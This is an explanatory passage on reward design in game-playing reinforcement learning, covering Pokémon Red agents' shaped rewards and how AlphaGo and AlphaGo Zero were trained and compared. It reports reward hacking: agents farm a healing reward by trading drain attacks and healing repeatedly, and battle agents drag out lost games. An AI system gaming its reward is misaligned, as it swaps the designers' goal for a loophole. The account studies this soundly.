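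An earlier version of AlphaStar used other hand-made incentives. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a league of agents with individual goals. For example, one agent might have to beat a range of opponents while building more of a particular unit. These goals were meant to produce varied opponents. One agent's odd preference can help the others improve, since they have to learn to beat it.

### Pokémon Red

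In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, a single player explores a large world, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. Self-play can't provide early successes because no opponent starts out as weak as the agent. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play roughly the first fifth of the game. The agents had to defeat a local champion called Brock, cross a maze of caves and complete several tasks in Cerulean City. Even this part of the game took tens of thousands of button presses.

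They used four intermediate rewards:

- 2 points for each completed event, such as winning an important battle or finishing a step in the story;
- 0.005 points for each new square of the map;
- up to 2.5 points for restoring a Pokémon's health;
- 0.5 points for each level the agent's Pokémon gained, falling to 0.125 once their levels added up to 22.

The researchers then removed or changed one reward at a time and trained five agents for each version. All the agents in the next table started with the Pokémon Squirtle. The human figures come from 30 games by skilled players.

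| Version | Milestones reached, out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 1,997 |
| All four rewards | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 4,275 |
| No reward for levels | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 4,560 |
| No reward for healing | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 5,637 |
| Exploration reward ten times as high | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 3,284 |
| No reward for exploration | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 35 |

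Without the reward for exploration, the agents visited only about 35 squares and reached no milestones. But when the researchers made this reward ten times as high, the agents visited fewer squares than with the original reward. They avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring. As a result, they rarely beat Brock and never reached the areas beyond. They also ran out of time sooner because they completed fewer events, each of which extends the game by 2,048 steps.

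The reward for levels may have been unnecessary. Agents trained without it reached slightly more milestones, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs and may be due to chance. Their strongest Pokémon ended up at almost the same level, about 27. Pleines and colleagues suggest these agents concentrated on events, many of which are battles that raise levels anyway.

The reward for healing encouraged the agents to visit Pokémon Centers, which restore health and serve as the place to restart after a defeat. Without this reward, the agents almost never visited one, so each defeat sent them back to their home town. But they also exploited the reward, because they received points for regaining health and lost none for getting hurt, the same fault as in the bicycle experiment. Fully healing one badly injured Pokémon was also worth more than beating Brock.

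Agents that started with a different Pokémon, Bulbasaur, found a nearly endless source of points in the healing reward. Bulbasaur and the Zubats, wild bats that live in the caves, both have attacks that drain health from an opponent. The agents kept trading these attacks with Zubats, then went to a Pokémon Center before Bulbasaur fainted. They healed about 399 times per game, compared with 13 for agents with Squirtle, and no Bulbasaur agent reached Cerulean City. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, 26% of games with Bulbasaur reached the city. In other versions, some agents stayed near home, fought wild Pokémon and had the player's mother heal them repeatedly.

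Discounting caused a different mistake. When the agents could choose their first Pokémon, they always took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle, so the reward for choosing it came one step sooner. With a discount factor of 0.997, getting an event's 2 points one step sooner was worth 0.006 points. Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, which reduced the 2 points for beating him to about 0.00024. Saving one step was therefore worth about 25 times as much as the discounted reward for beating Brock.

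None of the agents got past a tree that blocks the way to the third champion. To remove it, a player has to obtain an item, teach a move to a suitable Pokémon and use that move from a menu. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need another reward for these steps, but warn that each added reward could create new loopholes. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report that agents trained with heavy reward shaping still often repeat the same actions, open menus repeatedly or wander about. Their system combines a detailed set of rewards with several safeguards against such loops.

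Making the reward for winning much larger than the others reduces such problems but may not remove them. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents that learned two-player Pokémon battles from recorded games. Winning was worth 100 points, while knocking out an opposing Pokémon was worth 1 and restoring half of a Pokémon's health was worth 0.5. Even so, the agents tended to use healing moves to drag out battles they had clearly lost. This is probably because, when every move leads to almost certain defeat, the reward for winning no longer distinguishes between moves, so the agent's choice depends on the small rewards. This causes few extra losses, but a human opponent would notice it.

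### Whether the rewards were necessary

OpenAI Five shows that an agent can reach the highest level of play with rewards that differ from winning in known ways. Competition may have helped to limit the harm from that difference. If a Dota 2 team collects gold for too long, its opponents can destroy its base, and it also loses reward when they make progress because their rewards are subtracted from its own. The opponents in Pokémon Red don't get ahead while an agent wastes time, so Pleines and colleagues' agents could go on healing until the game ended.

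However, a strong result doesn't prove that the program needed its intermediate rewards. To test that, OpenAI would have had to train an agent without them for long enough to give it a chance to catch up, which it did not do for the five-on-five game. AlphaStar's tests measured the value of human data in general, most of which was not used in rewards.

Of these three games, Pokémon Red gives the best evidence that an intermediate reward was needed, since the agents made no progress without the exploration reward. But that reward contains very little expert knowledge, because it is the same for every new square, whether or not the square brings the player closer to the goal. Pleines and colleagues suggest replacing it with more general methods that reward an agent for encountering anything unfamiliar, but they did not test these methods.

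## How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero were trained

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. They try to enclose territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so no program can examine every way a game might continue. DeepMind's Go programs narrow the search by using neural networks to pick out promising moves and estimate who is winning.

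Unlike the Dota 2 and Pokémon agents, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero received no reward until the game ended. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the *Nature* paper on the first AlphaGo, defines the reward as zero at every step before the end, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

### Imitating human players

DeepMind began AlphaGo's training by teaching a 13-layer *policy network* to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

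The network received each position as 48 grids of numbers. Some showed where the stones were and how recently each had been played. Others contained facts a player would normally have to work out, such as how many stones a move would capture. Two grids marked moves that win or escape a *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can run across the board.

With only the raw board and the move history, accuracy was 55.7%. But the network that reached 57.0% was also larger, so the handcrafted features don't explain the whole gap. Between two networks of the same size, the features raised accuracy only from 54.7% to 55.4%. But small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal in play. When Silver and colleagues combined each of these two networks with AlphaGo's search, the one without the handcrafted features won 34% of games against the other.

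DeepMind also trained a simpler policy that predicted human moves from small patterns of stones and a few handcrafted rules. Its predictions were correct only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo used it for *rollouts*, fast simulated games played to the end to estimate who is winning.

### Refining the policy by self-play

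DeepMind then made a copy of the policy network and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game its weights θ (theta), the numbers that training adjusts, changed according to this rule:

Δθ ∝ z · ∂log p(a|s)/∂θ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move it played, and z is 1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. This crude form of credit assignment reinforces even the blunders in a won game, but after one day and 1.28 million games, the refined network beat the original more than 80% of the time. It probably helped that the network could already play like a human before this stage began.

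On a second pass through training, DeepMind replaced the game result z with z − v(s), where v(s) is the estimated value of the position. A move made in a position valued at 0.9 then gets a credit of 0.1 if the network wins and −1.9 if it loses. The change improved performance slightly.

### Learning to judge positions

The third stage produced a *value network*, which predicts the winner from a given position. DeepMind first trained one on complete human games, but it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so the network could recognise the game instead of learning to judge the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones.

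To prevent overfitting, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and took only one position from each. The original policy network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the refined network played the rest of the game for both sides. The value network then learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

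### How AlphaGo searches

During a game, AlphaGo chooses its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running many simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position at the edge. It favours moves that have done well so far, and moves that the policy network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
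2. **Expansion.** It can add this position to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal move a *prior probability*.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who is winning.
4. **Backup.** It adds one to the visit count of every move along the path and includes the new estimate in each move's average value.

After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A single misleading estimate can distort a move's average value but has less effect on its visit count.

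For the evaluation, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate v with the result z of one rollout:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

DeepMind set λ (lambda) to 0.5, so the value network's estimate and the rollout result count equally. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, which counts as 1, the position gets 0.6. The version that combined them won at least 95% of games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts.

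The search worked better with the original policy network than with the refined one, although the refined network was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. In its matches, AlphaGo therefore used a network trained purely on human games to suggest moves, and reinforcement learning affected its play only through the value network.

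### AlphaGo Zero's single network and random start

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) describes a single network that starts with random weights. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move (p) and a value (v) between −1 and 1. Its only inputs are the stones in the current and seven previous positions, and whose turn it is.

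AlphaGo's policy and value networks learned from games that the policies played without any search. AlphaGo Zero searches before every move of its training games and learns from the results of those searches. Training has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The best network so far plays batches of 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For each position, the system records the search's move probabilities and, once the game is over, the winner.
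3. A new version of the network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

If the two versions were equally strong, a 55% win rate would be two standard errors above the expected 50%, so the test screens out most lucky results.

The network's estimates are meaningless at the start, but the rules of Go determine the winner of each training game and of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. The network can learn from these results which positions tend to win, and later searches can use what it has learned. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It learned ladders, one of the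 first things human players learn, only much later. The first AlphaGo was given information about ladders as a handcrafted feature.

### Which move to examine next

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo Zero selects the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the move's average value in the simulations so far, P(s, a) is the prior probability the network assigns to it, and N(s, a) is its number of visits. ΣN is the total visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second term gives a bonus to moves with a high prior probability and few visits.

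Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits in all. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a prior of 0.6 and 80 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.4, a prior of 0.3 and 10 visits. Their scores are:

- Move A: 0.5 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.57
- Move B: 0.4 + 0.3 × 10/11 ≈ 0.67

The search therefore examines B next, although A has the better average and the higher prior. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its average stays at 0.4, A will have the higher score again after seven more visits (ignoring other moves). But if the search finds a strong reply that raises B's average to 0.7, B will get most of the remaining 1,500 simulations, and the search can end up choosing B even though the network gave A the higher prior.

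AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree so that its search also includes moves with almost no prior probability. The noise has a weight of one quarter in each adjusted prior.

### What the loss function teaches

When the search ends, AlphaGo Zero converts the visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves b, and τ (tau) is a *temperature* that controls how strongly the program favors the most visited moves. For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so each move's probability is its share of the visits. If the search in the example stopped after 100 visits, A would have a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1. After those 30 moves, τ is close to zero, so the program plays the most visited move.

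Training then adjusts the network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The value z is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if they lost. With v = 0.5, the term is 0.25 after a win and 2.25 after a loss. If players win 75% of games from similar positions, the term is smallest on average when v is 0.5, their chance of winning minus their chance of losing.

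The second term trains the network's move probabilities to match the search's. In the example, the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3. Suppose a third move, C, has both a prior and a search probability of 0.1. The term is then about 0.76, and it reaches its minimum of 0.64 when the two sets of probabilities match. Training therefore makes A more likely and B less likely, and the search starts with these better priors the next time a similar position arises.

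The third term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training positions. It contains no information about Go. The constant c in this formula is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the exploration constant in the selection rule.

### A learning signal at every move

The second term gives AlphaGo Zero something to learn from at every move, even though the only reward comes at the end. A 150-move game provides 150 sets of search probabilities as well as the final result. The search has already compared the alternatives in each position, so the network doesn't have to work out which moves were good from the result alone.

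A designer who rewards captures assumes in advance that captures are good. The search probabilities don't depend on that assumption, since they come from the rules, the network's current estimates and the results of earlier games. They can still favour captures too strongly if the network overrates them. But capturing too eagerly will lose games, and the first term of the loss function will then lower the network's value estimates for the resulting positions, so later searches will favour other moves. A hand-crafted reward for captures would stay the same even if it led to many lost games.

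The search probabilities are targets for the network's predictions, not intermediate rewards.

Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo without these targets, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. Jang's program used search to choose its moves, but its policy network learned only by copying the moves from games it had won. The program stopped improving when it was winning about half its games against KataGo. To explain why, the podcast's notes give the example of 100 games between equally strong players, with about 300 moves in each game. Perhaps one game is decided by a better move and the rest by chance. That leaves only one useful example among some 30,000 moves.

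Search usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone, according to Silver and colleagues, but it isn't guaranteed to find a better move at every position. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough. These estimates can improve slowly, because each game provides many search results but only one independent outcome. The search also has to be thorough enough to find moves the network doesn't already favor. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute may mostly repeat the network's initial preferences and so add little to its training.

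Search is therefore the main reason AlphaGo Zero could learn from an outcome-only reward. It also helped that every game of Go produces a winner. But some programs can train without tree search. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network by looking just one move ahead. If the best available move leads to a position worth −0.6 to the opponent, the current position gets a target of 0.6, much as in temporal-difference learning.

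In Connect Four, the resulting program scored slightly worse than an AlphaZero-style program that used 512 simulations per move, but in 7×7 Hex it clearly won. Its value estimates were more accurate in both games, and it needed far less computation. In 9×9 Go, it was weaker than an opponent with tree search, but adding its value estimates to that opponent's search made the opponent stronger. Boige and colleagues did not test full-sized Go. Their results suggest that an outcome-only reward can work without a deep search in training, at least in smaller games, as long as the program can use the rules to look ahead.

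### Four versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind named two versions of AlphaGo after the professionals they defeated, Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals online in January 2017.

| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Final result only | Final result only | Final result only | Final result only |
| Human games | Used to train the policy | Used to train the policy | Used for initial training | None |
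| Handcrafted features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Separate policy and value networks | Separate, larger policy and value networks | One combined network | One combined network |
| Hardware for playing | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The combined network is also a *residual* network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.

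AlphaGo Zero used the same reward as AlphaGo, but almost everything else changed. DeepMind removed human games, handcrafted features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore not direct evidence about intermediate rewards, as it would be if it had replaced a program that earned points for territory or captures.

The changes also came gradually. AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from games that AlphaGo played with search, and DeepMind repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues call this a first step towards AlphaGo Zero's method. AlphaGo Master already used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it still used human games, hand-crafted features and rollouts.

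### The knowledge AlphaGo Zero kept

Despite the words "without human knowledge" in its title, the 2017 paper lists the knowledge of Go that DeepMind did build in:

- **The rules.** The program knows which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and when the game is over. It needs this to search.
- **Scoring.** Training games use Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position.
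- **The board.** The network receives the position as a 19×19 grid, and its design suits that shape.
- **Symmetries.** Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. The network also always sees the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

The scoring rules matter because they define the reward. Human players often stop when they agree that a group of stones is doomed, even if nobody has captured it. As Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tromp–Taylor scoring counts such stones as alive, so a program has to capture them before the game ends. Training an agent only on game outcomes still requires a rule that identifies the winner without human judgement.

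AlphaGo Zero did not use some of the human knowledge built into earlier programs. For example, those programs all ruled out moves that fill a player's own *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero could make these moves and had to learn when they were bad.

DeepMind soon found that it could remove more of the Go-specific design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, and its search settings were almost the same for all three games. It still became slightly stronger at Go than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. However, it played 21 million training games, over four times as many, so the extra games may have made up for not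 using the symmetries.

### Training budgets

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. The first run produced 4.9 million games in three days. The second used a network about twice as deep and produced 29 million games in 40 days.

AlphaGo Zero needed the four TPUs in the table to play a match, but far more hardware to train. If the games in the first run averaged 150 moves, the program carried out about 735 million searches, totaling 1.2 trillion simulations. At 0.4 seconds per search, more than 1,100 searches would have had to run at once to finish in three days. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games.

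The first AlphaGo's three networks took about 29 days to train on 50 GPUs, not counting the time needed to generate the value network's games. It played over 31 million training games, more than AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, but needed only one network evaluation per move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so it needed about 250 times as many evaluations overall if the games were equally long. DeepMind replaced human examples with a great deal of computation. Such computation has since become much cheaper. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a project that once took a research team and millions of dollars now needs only a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

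## What AlphaGo Zero's margin does and does not measure

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and this version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Each program had two hours of thinking time per game in both matches, as in the match against Lee Sedol.

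In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) claims only that none of the human data was necessary. The matches support this more modest claim, since a program trained without human games became stronger than every earlier version. They don't show whether human knowledge had held those versions back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and training method from AlphaGo Lee.

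### Splitting the gap

DeepMind also held a tournament with five seconds per move and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The table shows each program's lead over the previous version and the score the Elo formula predicts for games between the two.

| Program | Elo | Lead over previous version | Predicted score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 97% | Larger networks, more training |
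| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% | New training method, one combined residual network |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 327 | 87% | No human games, handcrafted features or rollouts |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but 1,119 of those points (77%) separate Lee from AlphaGo Master. Master still used human games, handcrafted features and rollouts, so removing human knowledge can't explain that part of the gap. Only the remaining 327 points separate two programs, Master and Zero, that differ mainly in their use of human knowledge. Zero's 89–11 win over Master fits this figure well, since an 89% score corresponds to a lead of 363 points.

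The 100–0 result came from the three-day version, which did not play in the tournament. In *Zero performance*, a discussion on a mailing list for Go programmers, a developer notes that this version's ratings stop at around 4,300, which puts it well below Master, a program that started from human games. A clean sweep also gives only a lower limit on the difference in strength. A player who wins 97% of games has about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row, so the result is compatible with a lead of only about 600 rating points.

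Matches between related programs can also exaggerate differences. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation to avoid unrealistically high ratings. In a public Q&A in October 2017, David Silver said that AlphaGo was especially good at beating weaker versions of itself because it trained by self-play. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Master beat AlphaGo Lee even after giving it three handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. But Silver warned against drawing conclusions about handicap games with humans, since the networks had not trained for such games. Andy Okun, who reported on an AlphaGo event in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, relays professional players' explanation that AlphaGo tends to play slackly when it is ahead, so a version that receives three stones may let its opponent catch up.

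### What is known about AlphaGo Master

The 327 points may reflect more than the effect of human knowledge. Master and Zero shared a network design and algorithms, but Silver and colleagues don't report the number of blocks in Master's network or its training time, and both could matter a great deal. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from about 4,300 points to 5,185 when DeepMind doubled the number of blocks and trained it for 40 days instead of three.

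Any estimate of the computation used to train Master is rough, because it has to assume details that the paper leaves out. Epoch AI's *tracking large scale ai models* counts Master among the first AI models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. By one outside estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much computation as Master. Zero reached Master's level after about 21 of its 40 days of training, so if the estimate is right, the two programs were about equally strong after equal amounts of computation. The extra training could then account for the whole 327 points.

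It is also unclear how much human influence remained in Master by the end of its training. The paper says that Master's training began with human games. According to Okun, Silver said that the version that played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017 had trained entirely on self-play games by earlier versions. These statements can both be true if DeepMind used human games to set the network's starting weights and self-play for everything afterwards. The comparison with Zero would then be between two programs that learned mostly from self-play, one of which started from human games.

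Finally, the 327-point margin doesn't show how much each change contributed, because DeepMind removed the human games, handcrafted features and rollouts together. As an invented example, the match results don't rule out that dropping rollouts raised the rating by 400 points and dropping human games lowered it by 73.

### How much came from the network

DeepMind ran a controlled test of the network design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, then gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search and five seconds per move. Two used AlphaGo Lee's 12-layer design and two used AlphaGo Zero's residual design. Within each pair, one player had separate policy and value networks and the other had a single combined network.

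The residual design improved playing strength by over 600 Elo points. It also had more than three times as many layers, so the gain may come partly from depth. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more points. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting the winner. Silver and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to faster evaluation but more to training the same layers for two tasks, which makes them learn features useful for both.

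Together, these changes add about 1,200 points, slightly more than the gap between Lee and Master. The figures can't simply be subtracted from that gap, because all four networks learned from games played by a program that was already much stronger than Lee. In a full training run, a better network would also generate better games to learn from, and the new learning algorithm would contribute too. But the test shows that changes unrelated to human knowledge can produce a gain of this size.

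Silver and Hassabis acknowledge that the network and other changes helped, but give most of the credit to the new algorithm. They may be right, but Master used the same algorithm after starting from human games, so the algorithm's contribution is not evidence that the human games did harm.

The tournament also included a version of AlphaGo Zero that used its network without search and played the move assigned the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, just below AlphaGo Fan's. Search during play therefore added 2,130 points, more than six times the gap between Zero and Master.

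### The same network trained on human moves

Another experiment compared human data with self-play directly. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's 20-block design to predict moves from games on the KGS server, then combined it with search. At first this player was much stronger than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the human-trained player levelled off at about 3,500 points after some 40 hours.

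The next table shows how well the networks predicted moves and results in professional games. Lower errors are better.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network did, but it predicted the winner more accurately. The text of the paper says the human-trained network was better at predicting the winner, but the paper's error figures favour AlphaGo Zero. The stronger version of AlphaGo Zero also agreed with professionals slightly more often than the weaker one, possibly because its network was larger, so it improved without moving further from human play overall.

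The experiment shows a limit of imitation. Training a network to reproduce human moves penalizes it for preferring a better move to the one the human played, so the training gives it no incentive to find better moves. Search lets the finished player find some, but in this experiment the network never learned from them.

Part of the ceiling may come from the particular data. The KGS games were played by amateurs. If DeepMind used the same 160,000 games as for the first AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero learned from about 30 times as many games in its three-day run. When training on human games, Silver and colleagues also gave errors in predicting the winner a hundredth of their usual weight, to stop the network from memorising results. This probably weakened its judgement of positions, which the search relies on.

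The quality of human examples also mattered in the Japanese game shogi. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes the shogi program Bonanza. Its developer, Hoki, used 50,000 professional games to set its 50 million parameters. When Hoki added amateur games from the internet, Bonanza got weaker.

The limit on what a program can learn by imitation doesn't show that human data harms later self-play. Ponanza, a successor to Bonanza, started with parameters based on professional games, and from 2014 it played against itself to find stronger ones. In 2017 it became the first shogi program to beat the holder of the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in the game. Starting from human games evidently didn't stop it from improving, though it might have become even stronger without them.

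To measure any lasting harm from starting with human training, DeepMind would have had to train AlphaGo Zero twice with the same computing budget, once from random weights and once from the human-trained network. A reader in the 2017 Silver session asked what would happen if this training started from AlphaGo Lee's strategy, and whether that program's habits would "spoil" the result, but got no answer.

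### Corner sequences and ladders

The games AlphaGo Zero played during training give more specific evidence about human beliefs. Go players study *joseki*, standard corner sequences that people have refined over centuries. Silver and colleagues show that AlphaGo Zero found five common ones on its own. After 10 hours of training it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often chose a corner invasion that professionals also play, but it later switched to a new variation. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki humans played, then discarded some in favour of its own. Top players now study and use AlphaGo Zero's versions.

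We would expect this if some human joseki were slightly inferior. A program rewarded for playing them might never have given them up. But the paper reports how often AlphaGo Zero played each sequence, not how much the choice affected its chance of winning. The program may have settled by chance on one of two equally good sequences.

In other respects AlphaGo Zero confirmed what people already believed. It began by playing anywhere, even in the extreme corner of an empty board. Silver and his colleague Julian Schrittwieser said in 2017 that it came to favour three opening points near the corner that are also standard for human players. Late in training it tried a less common point further from the corner, then quickly returned to a familiar one.

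Learning from human games first doesn't prevent a program from finding new ideas either. AlphaGo Lee was first trained on human games, yet its Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol surprised professionals. Some thought its operator had made a mistake. The move was a *shoulder hit*, which is played diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo Lee played this one on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues recount that it turned out to be brilliant and is now part of human Go knowledge.

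AlphaGo Zero lacked the ladder features that *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) lists among the original AlphaGo's inputs, and it learned to read ladders late. Silver says that during training it sometimes played ladders out across the board, even when it already played the rest of the game well. In the games DeepMind analysed, the finished program read all the important ladders correctly. Leaving out this human knowledge therefore seems to have slowed AlphaGo Zero's learning without limiting its final strength, although DeepMind did not measure the delay.

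Silver says that before the match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo sometimes had what the team called "delusions", misjudging a position for many moves in a row. The team considered adding more Go knowledge to fix this, but he says they had the most success by using less knowledge and relying more on reinforcement learning. Since they changed both, his account doesn't show whether the knowledge had contributed to the problem.

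### When human moves were the better guide

The first AlphaGo's search worked better when the policy network suggesting moves to examine was trained on human moves than when it was the stronger one refined by self-play, probably because the human moves were more varied. But when Silver and colleagues compared value networks, which judge the resulting positions, the one trained on the refined policy's games was more useful than one based on the human-trained policy.

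If variety was the reason, the problem was the 2016 training method, which did nothing to keep the network suggesting good alternative moves. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from how the search divides its visits among moves, so it can learn to suggest several good moves without human games.

The 2016 result is still a reason not to judge guidance in isolation, since the policy that played better on its own was less useful in the complete program.

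### From human games to hand-crafted rewards

None of these experiments tests reward shaping, because every version of AlphaGo received the same outcome-only reward. The case against intermediate rewards therefore rests on an analogy between human games and hand-crafted rewards, which both carry people's beliefs about good play into training. Those beliefs can help a program early in training, but some may be wrong, and a program that learns from results may find better ways to play.

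The network trained only on human moves is the closest parallel to an agent with a badly designed reward. It was trained throughout to predict the human move, just as an agent rewarded for captures keeps receiving that reward even when the captures lose it the game. The network improved quickly, then levelled off below a player that had learned from game results.

Master is a weaker parallel to a hand-crafted reward, because human games only gave its training a starting point, which self-play could correct. A hand-crafted reward could do lasting harm even if starting from human games did Master no lasting harm.

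In other ways, the analogy with human games may exaggerate the danger of intermediate rewards. Human games specify a move for every position in them, whereas a small reward for captures leaves most decisions to the agent. The designer can also fade the reward out during training or base it on a potential function, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while training a network only to copy people allows no comparable safeguard.

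The analogy is weakest in what replaces the human guidance. When DeepMind removed human games, AlphaGo Zero's search still provided a target for every move. An agent that loses its intermediate rewards has no such replacement unless it can search. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents did not search, and in one-on-one games those trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly than those with intermediate rewards. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore weak evidence of how agents that cannot search would do without intermediate rewards.

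A direct test of intermediate rewards in Go would be to train two copies of AlphaGo Zero from the same random weights, with the same computing budget, and give one an extra reward for captures or territory. The AlphaGo papers do not report such an experiment.

### Why an outcome-only reward worked in Go

The rules of Go are exact, and simulating them takes little compute. AlphaGo Zero could try thousands of continuations without playing them in a real game, and each simulated position was exactly what those moves would produce on the board. Both players can also see the whole position. Silver and colleagues write that their method applies most directly to games like this, in which neither side has hidden information and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the 2017 session with Silver, Schrittwieser named hidden information as one of the largest differences between Go and StarCraft II,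 where players can't see the whole map.

Every game also had a definite end. AlphaGo Zero's training games stopped when both sides passed or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and a computer could then determine the winner. To save time, the program resigned games it evaluated as lost. DeepMind played 10% of games to the end to check that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. Each game therefore produced a reward within a limited number of moves, whereas a robot searching for a distant goal might go indefinitely without one.

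Self-play also meant that AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength. The result of a game provides the most information, one bit, when a win and a loss are equally likely. If an agent wins only 1% of its games, each result provides 0.08 bits on average, so it takes about 12 games to get as much information as from one even game. A beginner who trains only against a champion, or alone in a game with a distant goal, may fail almost every time.

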